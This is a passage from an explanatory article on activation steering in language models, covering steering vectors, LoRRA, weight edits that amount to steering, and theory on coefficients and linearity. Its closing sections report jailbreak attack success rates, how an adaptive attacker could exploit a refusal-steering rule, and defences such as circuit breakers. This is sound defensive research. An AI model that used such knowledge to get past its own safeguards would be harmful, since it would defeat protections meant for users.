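With τ = 0, this moves (−2, 0.5) to (−1.04, 1.78), which has a component of 0.8 along the steering direction, and leaves (−1, 2) unchanged. The developers compared both projection-aware versions with plain addition on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, after using malicious system prompts to make the models dishonest or dismissive. All three methods restored much of the models' normal behaviour, and the projection-aware versions preserved general ability better.

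### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the coefficient

*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who steer layer outputs usually steer either the single best layer or all of them. To find the best layer, they may try steering at each one, or check how well a simple classifier separates wanted from unwanted examples using that layer's outputs. The classifier takes less compute, but it measures how well a concept can be read from a layer, which may not predict how well steering there controls the model. The layers where steering works tend to be in the middle of the model. Nelwan and Wicaksono found this in two 8-billion-parameter models, and Subramani and colleagues had found it earlier in GPT-2.

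Researchers can also apply the vector inside a layer. Li and colleagues steered only the attention heads whose outputs best separated true from false answers, which worked better than steering all of them. Torop and colleagues instead edited the quantities from which a head computes its output. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

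Torop and colleagues worked out what happens when one adds a constant vector to each of these. Adding αv to every value adds exactly αv to the head's output, because the weights add up to 1. Adding αq to the query changes which tokens the head draws on. For tokens i and j with keys kᵢ and kⱼ, it multiplies the ratio of their weights by

exp(α q·(kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. Tokens whose keys point along q therefore gain weight at the expense of others. Adding a constant to every key has no effect, since it raises all the comparisons by the same amount. Steering queries, values or both gave the best results in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

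Methods also differ in which tokens they edit. Torop and colleagues add the vector at every token, including prompt tokens. Nelwan and Wicaksono add it only at the last token at each generation step. This leaves the rest of the prompt unedited at the steered layers, so the vector steers the answer without changing how the model first processes the question.

A coefficient's effect depends on the vector's length. A coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between unwanted and wanted examples if the vector is an unscaled difference in means, but it may be far too small to matter if the vector has length 1. Coefficients from papers that scale their vectors differently are not comparable. Researchers usually try several values, because a small coefficient has little effect and a very large one damages the model's answers.

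### Why edits at several layers compound

Let F(h) be everything a layer adds to the residual stream. Without steering, the stream after the layer is h + F(h). If αv is added just before the layer, the stream after it is

h + αv + F(h + αv)

A residual layer maps its input h to h + F(h), so adding αv to the input shifts the output by αv + [F(h + αv) − F(h)]. The first term is the original push, and the bracketed term is the layer's response to it. Adding αv again before the next layer makes the direct push 2αv, and that layer then responds to the larger shift. A coefficient that works when the vector is added at one layer can therefore be much too strong when it is added at several.

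Nelwan and Wicaksono tested steering at one or more layers, using yes/no questions about behavioural traits. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer matching the trait. For the trait "desire to create allies", Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 81.2 per cent without steering. Steering the layer with the largest average effect raised this to 90.3 per cent. Steering the two strongest layers gave 89.2 per cent, and steering the three strongest gave 80.6 per cent, slightly below the unsteered model. Steering three layers chosen by a different method gave 92.0 per cent, so the effect depends on which layers are steered as well as how many.

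One remedy is to divide the coefficient by √K when steering K layers. This keeps the length of their sum constant if the vectors are at right angles, but vectors from neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in the middle layers of Llama. Three vectors of length 1 with that similarity add up to a vector of length √(3 + 6 × 0.65) = 2.6, and dividing by √3 only reduces this to 1.5. This calculation ignores how the layers respond to the added vectors.

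Nelwan and Wicaksono also trained a small network to choose the layers for each prompt. With three layers, it raised the score for the same trait to 97.1 per cent. Much of the benefit came from predicting whether "yes" or "no" matched the trait. Using one fixed set of layers for predicted "yes" answers and another for predicted "no" answers matched or beat choosing layers for each prompt in 19 of 24 comparisons. The layers may therefore partly control which word the model favours, and Nelwan and Wicaksono limit their conclusions to the answers rather than the traits.

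Intervening at several layers is less of a problem with clamping and removal than with addition, because setting a component to the same value twice has no extra direct effect. But removing a component at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can add it back to the residual stream.

### Contrast vectors and LoRRA

A reading vector pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues thought this might make it a weak control method, and proposed computing a new vector for each input. To make a model more truthful, they run the user's question with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer". The difference between the activations is the contrast vector for question x:

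v(x) = h(x, truthful) − h(x, untruthful)

This vector is then added to the activations while the model processes the question without either instruction. Because both runs contain the same question, their difference can capture what truthfulness involves for that particular question.

When several layers are steered, an edit at an early layer changes the input to the later ones, so contrast vectors computed for those layers from unedited runs lose some of their effect. Zou and colleagues therefore edit the earliest layer first, compute the next layer's contrast vector with that edit in place, and so on through the later layers. The procedure takes over three times as much computing as an ordinary answer, because each question needs two extra runs and the vectors must be updated.

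Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves this cost to training. It uses low-rank adapters, which change a weight matrix W by the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

An adapter of rank 8 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Zou and colleagues attached adapters only to the attention weights and trained them to reproduce the shift that a contrast vector would cause.

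For each training example, they take an instruction and an answer from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and prepare a neutral version x, a version x⁺ with the wanted instruction and a version x⁻ with the unwanted one. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, supplies the target for each chosen layer:

target = h(x) + α(h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)) + βv

The last term adds an optional reading vector v with its own coefficient β. The model with adapters then processes the neutral version, and training reduces the distance between its activations and the target:

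loss = ‖h_adapted(x) − target‖

Only the tokens of the answer count towards this loss. The training target is a change in the activations on a fixed text, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses the text of a better answer as the target. Merging the adapters into the weights after training avoids any extra computation when the model answers.

### Results on TruthfulQA and in text games

Zou and colleagues compared these methods on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Each score is the percentage of questions on which the model assigned the true answer the highest probability.

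| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation Addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The version of Activation Addition used here takes the difference between the activations at the last tokens of the two instructions. Zou and colleagues report that it did better than Turner and colleagues' original method. They also tried asking the model to be more truthful, but this did not improve its score.

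For the 13B model, contrast vectors added 18.1 points and the reading vector added 6.5, which suggests that a fixed direction misses much of what separates true from false answers to a particular question. LoRRA added 11.6 points without the extra computation that contrast vectors need for each answer. The reading vectors and the LoRRA training data came from Alpaca, so their gains didn't depend on having seen benchmark questions.

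By reading truthfulness from the 13B model's activations, Zou and colleagues got between 50 and 54 per cent accuracy, depending on the examples they used to find the direction. Contrast vectors also raised the accuracy of the model's answers to that level. These are old models, though, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure whether a model writes truthful answers of its own.

The effects were smaller when the model had to act over many steps. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to change power-seeking and immoral tendencies in the same two models, then had them play 30 text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores players for power-seeking and immoral actions as well as for reaching the game's goals. Steering lowered the power and immorality scores by 4 to 7 per cent. Steering away from power lowered the power score from 106.2 to 100.0 for the 7B model and from 105.4 to 99.9 for the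 13B model. Steering away from immorality lowered the immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 for the 7B model and from 96.6 to 92.4 for the 13B model.

The average game reward hardly changed for the 7B model, at 19.4 compared with 19.5, and rose from 17.7 to 18.8 for the 13B model. Steering the other way raised the immorality score by almost 10 points for the 7B model but by only 1 for the 13B model, whose power score rose by just 0.1.

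### Steering during training

LoRRA uses training to make a shift permanent. Researchers working with Anthropic instead applied a shift during training to prevent a permanent change, in work published in 2025 on persona vectors. These are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The researchers derived them from opposite instructions, as with the honesty direction.

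Fine-tuning on flawed answers can make a model more sycophantic. Adding the sycophancy vector during training and removing it afterwards can limit this effect. Suppose the model's component along the vector is 1 and fitting the training answers requires 3. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the missing 2. If the researcher adds 2 during training, training changes the weights less, and the component is still about 1 once the addition stops. In experiments, this method limited the unwanted change and did less damage to general ability than steering against the trait after training.

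Steering vectors can also be trained while all the model's original weights stay frozen. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) did this with four base models, training one vector per layer. On the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, this matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning and in several cases exceeded it. A constant shift seems unlikely to teach a model much mathematics, so the result supports the view that these models already had the necessary skills and that the vectors made them use those skills more often.

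*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the same subtraction to weights instead of activations. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract the second copy's weight changes from the first's. Adding the result to the original weights promotes the behaviour, and subtracting it suppresses the behaviour. They use this method to reduce sycophancy. The weight change can alter many layers in ways that no single steering vector would reproduce.

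### A weight edit that was steering

Some weight edits amount to steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Before the edit, the small model had been repeating the same lines until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as a sign that language models will soon optimize network weights directly, by reasoning about them.

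*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) uses Astra's published logs to explain how Astra made the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The loop direction u is the difference in means between the looping and the productive texts, scaled to length 1.

Astra then used this direction to change the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19. Each of these ends in a matrix whose columns w₁, w₂ and so on are vectors that the layer can write into the residual stream. The layer multiplies each column by an internal activation a₁, a₂ and so on, and adds up the results. Astra changed 64 columns in each layer by the rule

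wⱼ′ = wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u

With a factor of 1 instead of 6, the edit would delete the column's component along u, as projection removal does. A factor of 6 multiplies the component by −5, so a column that pushed towards looping now pushes away from it five times as hard. In Astra's trials on training problems, the unedited model scored about 9 per cent. Deleting the component from every column in both layers raised the score to 33 per cent, and the final edit raised it to 55 per cent. The choice of u mattered, since a random direction gave only 12.5 per cent.

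Since every column changes by a multiple of u, the edit to each layer has the combined effect

h′ = h + (c·a)u, where cⱼ = −6(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest

This is plain addition with the fixed coefficient replaced by c·a, which changes from token to token. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering. They improved on it by keeping u fixed and training the vector that sets the steering strength. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much more effective direction than the small model's own reasoning did.

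Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, had already objected that Takehi and colleagues' summary treated different experiments as one. Astra identified what some small networks did by reading their raw weights, but it improved Qwen by writing and running Python programs. The edit worked well and is still impressive as automated research, but it is evidence that steering works at least as much as it is evidence for a new way of programming weights.

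In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra run 16 more searches on two sizes of Qwen3.5. In one, it changed 1,023 numbers in a single column of a feed-forward matrix, which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent. Changing one column adds a fixed vector whose strength depends on one internal activation, so this edit is also context-dependent steering. Another search for the same task changed over a million numbers along one direction and raised accuracy by only 5 points. In six of the 16 searches, Astra found no edit it could validate and kept the original weights.

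A weight edit can also reproduce the effect of adding a steering vector. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained small sets of weights in the same Qwen model to stop the loops. The model has no bias terms, so training couldn't directly add a constant to a layer's output. The training signal was strongest for weights that multiply activations that were already nearly constant, one of which had a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If such an activation has mean μ and training changes its column of the weight matrix by Δ, the layer adds roughly μΔ at every token, which is a constant steering vector.

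To check this, Syed trained an edit confined to four such columns in the first three layers and calculated the constant vector it should add in each layer. He then added those three vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems from MATH-500, the model with vectors scored 45.8 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the model with edited weights and 11.5 per cent for the unedited model. The match wasn't complete, since the model with vectors finished its reasoning on 57 problems and the one with edited weights on 69.

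Syed also compared Astra's edit with a trained edit of 1,398 weights, about two thirds of which were in those four columns. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained edit scored 39.5 per cent and Astra's 6.7 per cent. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent and the trained edit 45.7 per cent. The trained edit made the model finish more often, but 52 per cent of its finished answers were correct, compared with 77 per cent for Astra's. Constantly pushing the model to finish apparently cuts some useful reasoning short. Combining Astra's edit with a larger trained edit at half strength raised the score to 62.2 per cent, higher than either achieved alone.

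## Why adding a vector can work, and when it should fail

The linear representation hypothesis describes how a model stores concepts, but whether steering works also depends on how later layers use them. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes the precise form of the hypothesis from a July 2024 update by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who divides it into two claims. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that the length along a concept's direction represents how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is of its presence.

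Each claim implies a prediction about steering. Suppose the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, in the notation of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Adding αW₁ changes x₁ to x₁ + α and nothing else. If length represents intensity, a larger α should produce more of the same concept, at least until the model's output breaks down. If concepts combine by addition, adding W₁ + W₂ should produce both, so a vector for weddings plus a vector for French should give French text about weddings.

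### Why a moderate push can pay

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, scale the steering vectors to length 1 and multiply them all by the coefficient α. They prove that, for small α, the wanted behaviour increases in proportion to α and helpfulness decreases in proportion to α².

They measure behaviour by B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which runs from −1 to +1. If B₀ is its value without steering, the first theorem is

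B ≥ tanh(gα + arctanh B₀)

The number g depends on the model and on how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. The bound is easier to read as odds. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and adding a fixed amount to a logit multiplies the token's odds by a fixed factor. The theorem is equivalent to

odds of an aligned answer ≥ e^(2gα) × odds without steering

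If g = 0.5 and a model gives aligned answers 25 per cent of the time, a coefficient of 1 raises this to at least 47 per cent, a coefficient of 2 to at least 71 per cent, and a coefficient of 3 to at least 87 per cent. The gain is nearly linear at first and then flattens as the probability approaches 1.

This requires a strong assumption. For the particular query, the combined effect of all the edits, after passing through the remaining layers, must be a change in the final layer that favors aligned answers over misaligned ones by a definite margin. Wolf and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that steering vectors come from contrasting good and bad examples, and so already separate the two at the layers where researchers extract the vectors. They also show that a weaker version, which allows imperfect separation, gives similar results.

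The second theorem concerns queries that have nothing to do with the steered behaviour, such as a law question put to a model steered towards harmlessness. Here Wolf and colleagues assume that the push acts as random noise on the logits of the most likely answers. Suppose it raises the logit of one wrong answer by x and lowers that of another, equally likely one by x. Their combined weight then changes by the factor

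(e^x + e^−x) / 2 ≈ 1 + x²/2

The parts proportional to x cancel, and what remains is a small increase in the weight of wrong answers that grows with the square of the push. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, the theorem gives, with high probability,

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) q (1 + c²α²/2))

Here c measures how much noise steering adds, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how loose the bound is.

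Halving the coefficient α therefore halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so steering with a small coefficient should do little damage. This assumes that the noise has no preferred direction. If the push systematically makes the correct answer less likely, as a refusal vector might on a question about poisons, the loss is also proportional to α and a small push no longer has this advantage.

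The second bound is also looser than the summary "helpfulness falls quadratically" suggests. Wolf and colleagues obtain q values of at most 0.5. With q = 0.5 and P₀ = 0.8, the bound at α = 0 is 0.89, above the true value of 0.8. With c = 0.5, it doesn't fall below 0.8 until α exceeds 2.8. The theorem therefore rules out keeping full helpfulness under strong steering, but doesn't prove that weak steering reduces helpfulness at all.

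Wolf and colleagues conclude from the first theorem that a large enough coefficient can produce an aligned answer under any adversarial attack. They contrast this with an earlier proof that attackers can always undo alignment by prompting. But if an attack has reduced the odds of an aligned answer to one in a million, then with g = 0.5 a coefficient of about 14 is needed to guarantee even odds. In the example above, the second theorem would then cap the probability of a correct answer at about 24 per cent. The guarantee fails if the attack changes the activations so much that the vector no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

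### The check on Llama models

To test both theorems, Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, which had no safety training, towards harmless and non-racist answers, and steered the safety-trained chat version towards harmful and racist ones. They built the chat model's harmfulness vector by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. This didn't work on the model without safety training because it complied with both, so they contrasted good and bad responses instead.

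As α increased, B followed the predicted curve for all four combinations, and in each it had gone from negative to positive by α = 2.5. The researchers then applied the same vectors while the models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as international law and medical genetics. The probability of the correct answer was highest near α = 0 and fell roughly as a parabola on either side, though the loss was still modest at α = 2.5. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell in the same way.

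The theory predicted the shapes of the curves better than the sizes of the effects. Fitting the first theorem's curve to the measured behaviour gave values of g between 0.5 and 3, while direct estimates from the final-layer activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. For c, the fitted values were 0.33 to 0.66 and the direct estimates were 0.1 to 0.4. A researcher with only the direct estimates would have expected a much weaker effect than occurred, and would still have had to try several coefficients.

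### Small and very large coefficients

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives more exact results for a difference in means by studying a much simpler model, which assigns each context a vector and converts that vector to logits with a single matrix. In the paper's artificial data, each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains only one concept. The paper also assumes that the model has learned the data's probabilities perfectly.

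Under these conditions the effect of steering on a token z reduces to

steered probability of z ∝ p(z) × e^(αM(z))

where p(z) is the probability without steering and M(z) is the average log probability of z in contexts with the concept minus the average in contexts without it. Suppose "ecstatic" has a probability of 1 per cent and M = 2, "happy" has 9 per cent and M = 1, and all other words together have 90 per cent and M = 0.

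| Coefficient | ecstatic | happy | other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% |

The concept's total probability keeps rising, from 10 per cent to 57 and then 97. But the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because "ecstatic" has a larger M and eventually takes probability from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern and that tokens unrelated to the target peak at smaller coefficients than related ones. A moderate coefficient can therefore favour the concept while leaving several words probable. The peaks occur at different coefficients in different contexts, which suggests choosing the coefficient separately for each prompt.

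They also prove that the average prediction error on the training data grows with α² when α is near zero. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error, so the error curve is flat there and a small step in either direction raises the error only slightly. This is the local result missing from Wolf and colleagues' looser bound, though it is proved for a far simpler model.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out that when the coefficient is very large, real transformers predict the same next tokens whatever the prompt. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before converting it into probabilities, so once αv is much longer than everything else in the sum, only the direction of v affects the output. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely tokens for models steered towards joy included "happiness" and "laughter". The prediction error stopped growing at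 that stage because the output no longer depended on the input.

Tests on 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly agreed with the theory. For every model, the prediction error on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength. As the strength increased, the concept usually became more common, following an S-shaped curve, but in some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

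### When concepts lie on a circle

Adding a constant vector should fail if a concept's values don't lie along a line, as with the days of the week. When Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked Llama-3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, the activations for the seven days formed a circle. The model's output probabilities had the same structure. When its answer was Monday, for example, it gave Sunday and Tuesday higher probabilities than Thursday.

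If the days of the week sit at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point lies outside the circle and has shifted slightly back towards Wednesday, so the nearest day is still Thursday rather than Friday. Averaging all seven steps from each day to the next makes the problem worse, because the steps form a closed loop and their mean is zero, which leaves no steering vector.

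If the days of the week lie on a circle, rotating the activation by a seventh of a turn would move every day to the next one. The required change differs for each day, but is a linear function of the activation. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* (2024) proposes this more general kind of edit. In its toy classification tasks, these edits did better than fixed vectors when steering required complicated changes, but needed more data than fixed vectors did when the task was easy.

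### One direction, four tasks

The weekday circle still has a simple structure, and a linear classifier can read it. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, looked for steering vectors that contradict the two claims more directly. He used gradient descent to train vectors that make desired answers likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions.

In one experiment, multiplying a single direction v by four different coefficients steered the model towards four different tasks, with each multiple producing one task and not the other three. One task was to write negatively about everyday subjects, such as a weekly visit to the corner shop. If the vector's length represented only intensity, a larger coefficient would have produced more of the first task instead of a different one.

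In the other experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts the view that adding vectors combines their effects, which predicts a mixture of the first two tasks.

Such results are possible because the layers after the edit are not linear. A common component of feed-forward layers computes max(0, s), which is zero until its input s becomes positive. Three of these can be combined into

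max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

This combination is zero up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, then falls back to zero at s = 3 and stays there. If s is the activation's component along v, the combination responds to a push of length 2 but not to one of length 4. Similar combinations centred on other lengths could trigger other tasks. A component that computes max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1) outputs zero for a push of length 1 along either of two directions but responds when both are present. Language models contain many thousands of such components, and gradient descent can search for a direction that uses them. This construction shows that a network can behave this way, but it doesn't identify the mechanism in Hewitt's models.

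### Are optimised vectors natural?

These vectors may be artefacts of the search, because training them may produce a direction that the model never uses when it processes or generates ordinary text. A difference in means, by contrast, is computed from activations that the model itself produced.

Hewitt sees no reason to regard differences in means, or vectors from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into a small number of active features), as more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. He argues that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and do less damage to the quality of the text, and that averages in high-dimensional spaces are strange objects too. The weekday example supports his point about averages, since the average of the seven days is the centre of the circle, which represents no day.

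Hewitt's argument from performance is weaker, because a vector can control behaviour very well through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. He invites critics to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist. One could check whether all four coefficients lie within the range that ordinary text moves activations along his direction.

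In a post on intuitions about steering vectors, Africa (2026) takes the other side, arguing, partly on grounds of naturalness, that a difference in means should be expected to work. Hewitt sees some merit in this argument, but replies that the method doesn't work especially well compared with optimised vectors and that its interventions aren't necessarily natural. Im and Li's theorem doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it holds whether or not the model uses the difference-in-means direction.

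Hewitt also grants that his results do not refute the weak version of the hypothesis, because some directions may be truly linear. He calls linearity an interesting approximation in some contexts, but objects to relying on it for safety. His two constructed cases prove that a direction's meaning can change with the vector's length, but they do not show how often this happens with ordinary steering vectors.

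A steering vector that makes a model more honest at a coefficient of 2 doesn't necessarily represent honesty, and a coefficient of 4 won't necessarily make the model more honest still. There may not even be a single direction for a given behaviour. The blogger jacob g w found several steering vectors in one model that triggered very similar behaviour although they were at right angles to one another. Measuring the model's activations along any one of these vectors would not detect steering along the others.

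### Why the same vector affects inputs differently

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that a vector can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Im and Li note that their theorem allows this, since the shift with the smallest average error may be far from the best shift for a particular input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation.

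Even if each concept has a fixed direction, independent concepts cannot always all be at right angles. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing the activation along one also moves it along those that overlap with it.

For a particular input, let r be the model's current output and r* a fluent output that expresses the target concept. The ideal steering vector for that input is r* − r, and its direction is the axis of the cylinder. A real steering vector, averaged over many inputs, usually deviates from this axis. Gao and colleagues describe the important part of the deviation by its position in the normal plane, which is perpendicular to the axis. A deviation towards the target concept helps bring it out, while one towards competing concepts delays or suppresses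 it. Steering works well in parts of the plane called sensitive sectors.

Suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0), and two steering vectors are (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0). Both make the same angle with the axis, so measuring their alignment with it doesn't distinguish them. But if a positive second coordinate favours the target concept, the first vector will work better. The axis and the sectors are different for another input, and the second vector may work better there.

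Gao and colleagues prove that knowing the steering vector and the axis is enough to calculate the size of the deviation, but not to reliably infer the sensitive sector. This is because different mixtures of overlapping concepts can add up to the same vector. For example, if three concepts in two dimensions lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone. Even calculating the size requires an example of a successful output for that input, because the axis can't be found without one.

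The researchers tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They first shrank the part of each steering vector perpendicular to the input's own axis. Removing that part completely gave the most stable text. Leaving it in made both the concept and incoherent text appear at lower coefficients, so it is not only contamination but also contributes to the intended effect.

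Next they asked whether inputs with similar axes respond similarly to the same vector. Across pairs of inputs, they correlated the similarity of the axes with the difference in the coefficient at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result is weak support for sectors in particular, since the correlation would also be near zero if responses varied for some unrelated reason.

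Maps made for individual inputs give more direct evidence. Gao and colleagues trained steering vectors at 20 maximum lengths, used the main directions of variation among them as the axis and the plane, and measured how well the model produced the target text at many points around the axis. The regions where it did well or poorly stayed in roughly the same places along the axis. These maps rely on vectors found by gradient descent, so the dispute over naturalness also applies to them.

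The cylindrical hypothesis also doesn't explain Hewitt's direction with four tasks. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its angle to the axis or its position around the axis. Under the hypothesis, lengthening should therefore bring out the target concept sooner or later, or damage the text, but not switch the model to a different task.

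## Experiments on resistance to adversarial prompts

Zou and colleagues (2023) found that Vicuna-13B's activations still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones when a jailbreak made the model comply. They also tested whether steering could use this difference to make the model refuse. Later defences use other vectors and rules, and some change the weights, but most also assume that harmful requests or answers can be recognised from the activations.

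### Steering Vicuna-13B towards refusal

To find a harmfulness direction, the researchers took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one, subtracted the activations and applied PCA to the differences. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent under both a short manual jailbreak and a string found by automated search. The prompts still contained the harmful words, which a classifier could detect, but the result counts against the theory that these jailbreaks work by making harmful instructions look harmless inside the model.

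Adding the direction to every activation could make the model treat all instructions as harmful. Zou and colleagues therefore compared plain addition with the piece-wise rule, which pushes each activation further towards the side it is already on. They used 500 new instructions, half of them harmful.

| Attack | Steering | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
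| None | None | 99 | 94 |
| None | Addition | 99 | 86 |
| None | Piece-wise rule | 99 | 88 |
| Manual jailbreak | None | 65 | 98 |
| Manual jailbreak | Addition | 78 | 95 |
| Manual jailbreak | Piece-wise rule | 84 | 96 |
| Automated string | None | 16 | 98 |
| Automated string | Addition | 81 | 92 |
| Automated string | Piece-wise rule | 83 | 92 |

The piece-wise rule stopped most of the attacks that had previously worked. The evidence is weak for Zou and colleagues' claim that plain addition forces a sharper trade-off. Against the automated string, the two methods differ by two percentage points, or about five of the 250 harmful instructions.

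Without an attack, the piece-wise rule raised the share of harmless requests that the model didn't answer from 6 to 12 per cent and did not improve its handling of harmful ones. If one request in a thousand carried the automated string, steering would stop about two more attacks in 3,000 requests and turn away about 180 more harmless requests.

The experiment used one model and two existing attacks, neither of which was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker could exploit the piece-wise rule, which would push a harmful request further towards compliance if its activation fell on the harmless side. Steering can also weaken refusal directly, as it did when the same researchers added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B.

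### Circuit breakers

Many of the same researchers later targeted the answer instead of the request. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the model must pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer. They train the model so that those states no longer lead to a harmful answer.

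The method, which they call representation rerouting, uses low-rank adapters as LoRRA does. The original model processes a text and produces the activation h, and the model with adapters produces h′. On harmful texts, training minimizes

max(0, cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h is (3, 4), for example, an unchanged h′ has a loss of 1 and (−4, 3) has a loss of 0. Any activation at right angles to the old one will do, so the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. On texts where the model should behave as before, training minimizes the distance

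‖h − h′‖

At the start, all the weight is on the first loss. It then shifts gradually until the two losses count equally.

A safety-trained model would normally refuse a harmful request, and its activations would then be those of a refusal. Many of the harmful examples therefore contained only the answer, without the request. The other set contained ordinary conversations and harmless questions that models tend to refuse by mistake. For Llama-3, it also included refusals, to keep training from damaging the model's existing refusals.

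"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate, averaged over nine attacks and a condition with no attack, from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B. A version of Mistral trained against one attack averaged 31.7 per cent. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.60 to 6.00, while the version with circuit breakers scored 7.53. The most successful attack on the circuit-breaker version used another language model to rewrite the requests and succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time.

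On a sample of real users' requests, over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama-3. When the researchers trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model was best protected against harms similar to those in its training category. The defence therefore needs examples of the kinds of harm it should prevent, though not of every attack. The main tests covered only single requests, not long conversations.

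Zou and colleagues achieved much of the gain without changing the model's activations. They trained a small neural network to recognize harmful answers from Mistral's activations, and stopped any answer that it flagged. On five of the test conditions, this lowered the average success rate of attacks from 80.6 to 14.3 per cent. Circuit breakers lowered it to 11.2 per cent, with about the same rate of over-refusal. But the attackers in this test didn't know about the network or try to evade it.

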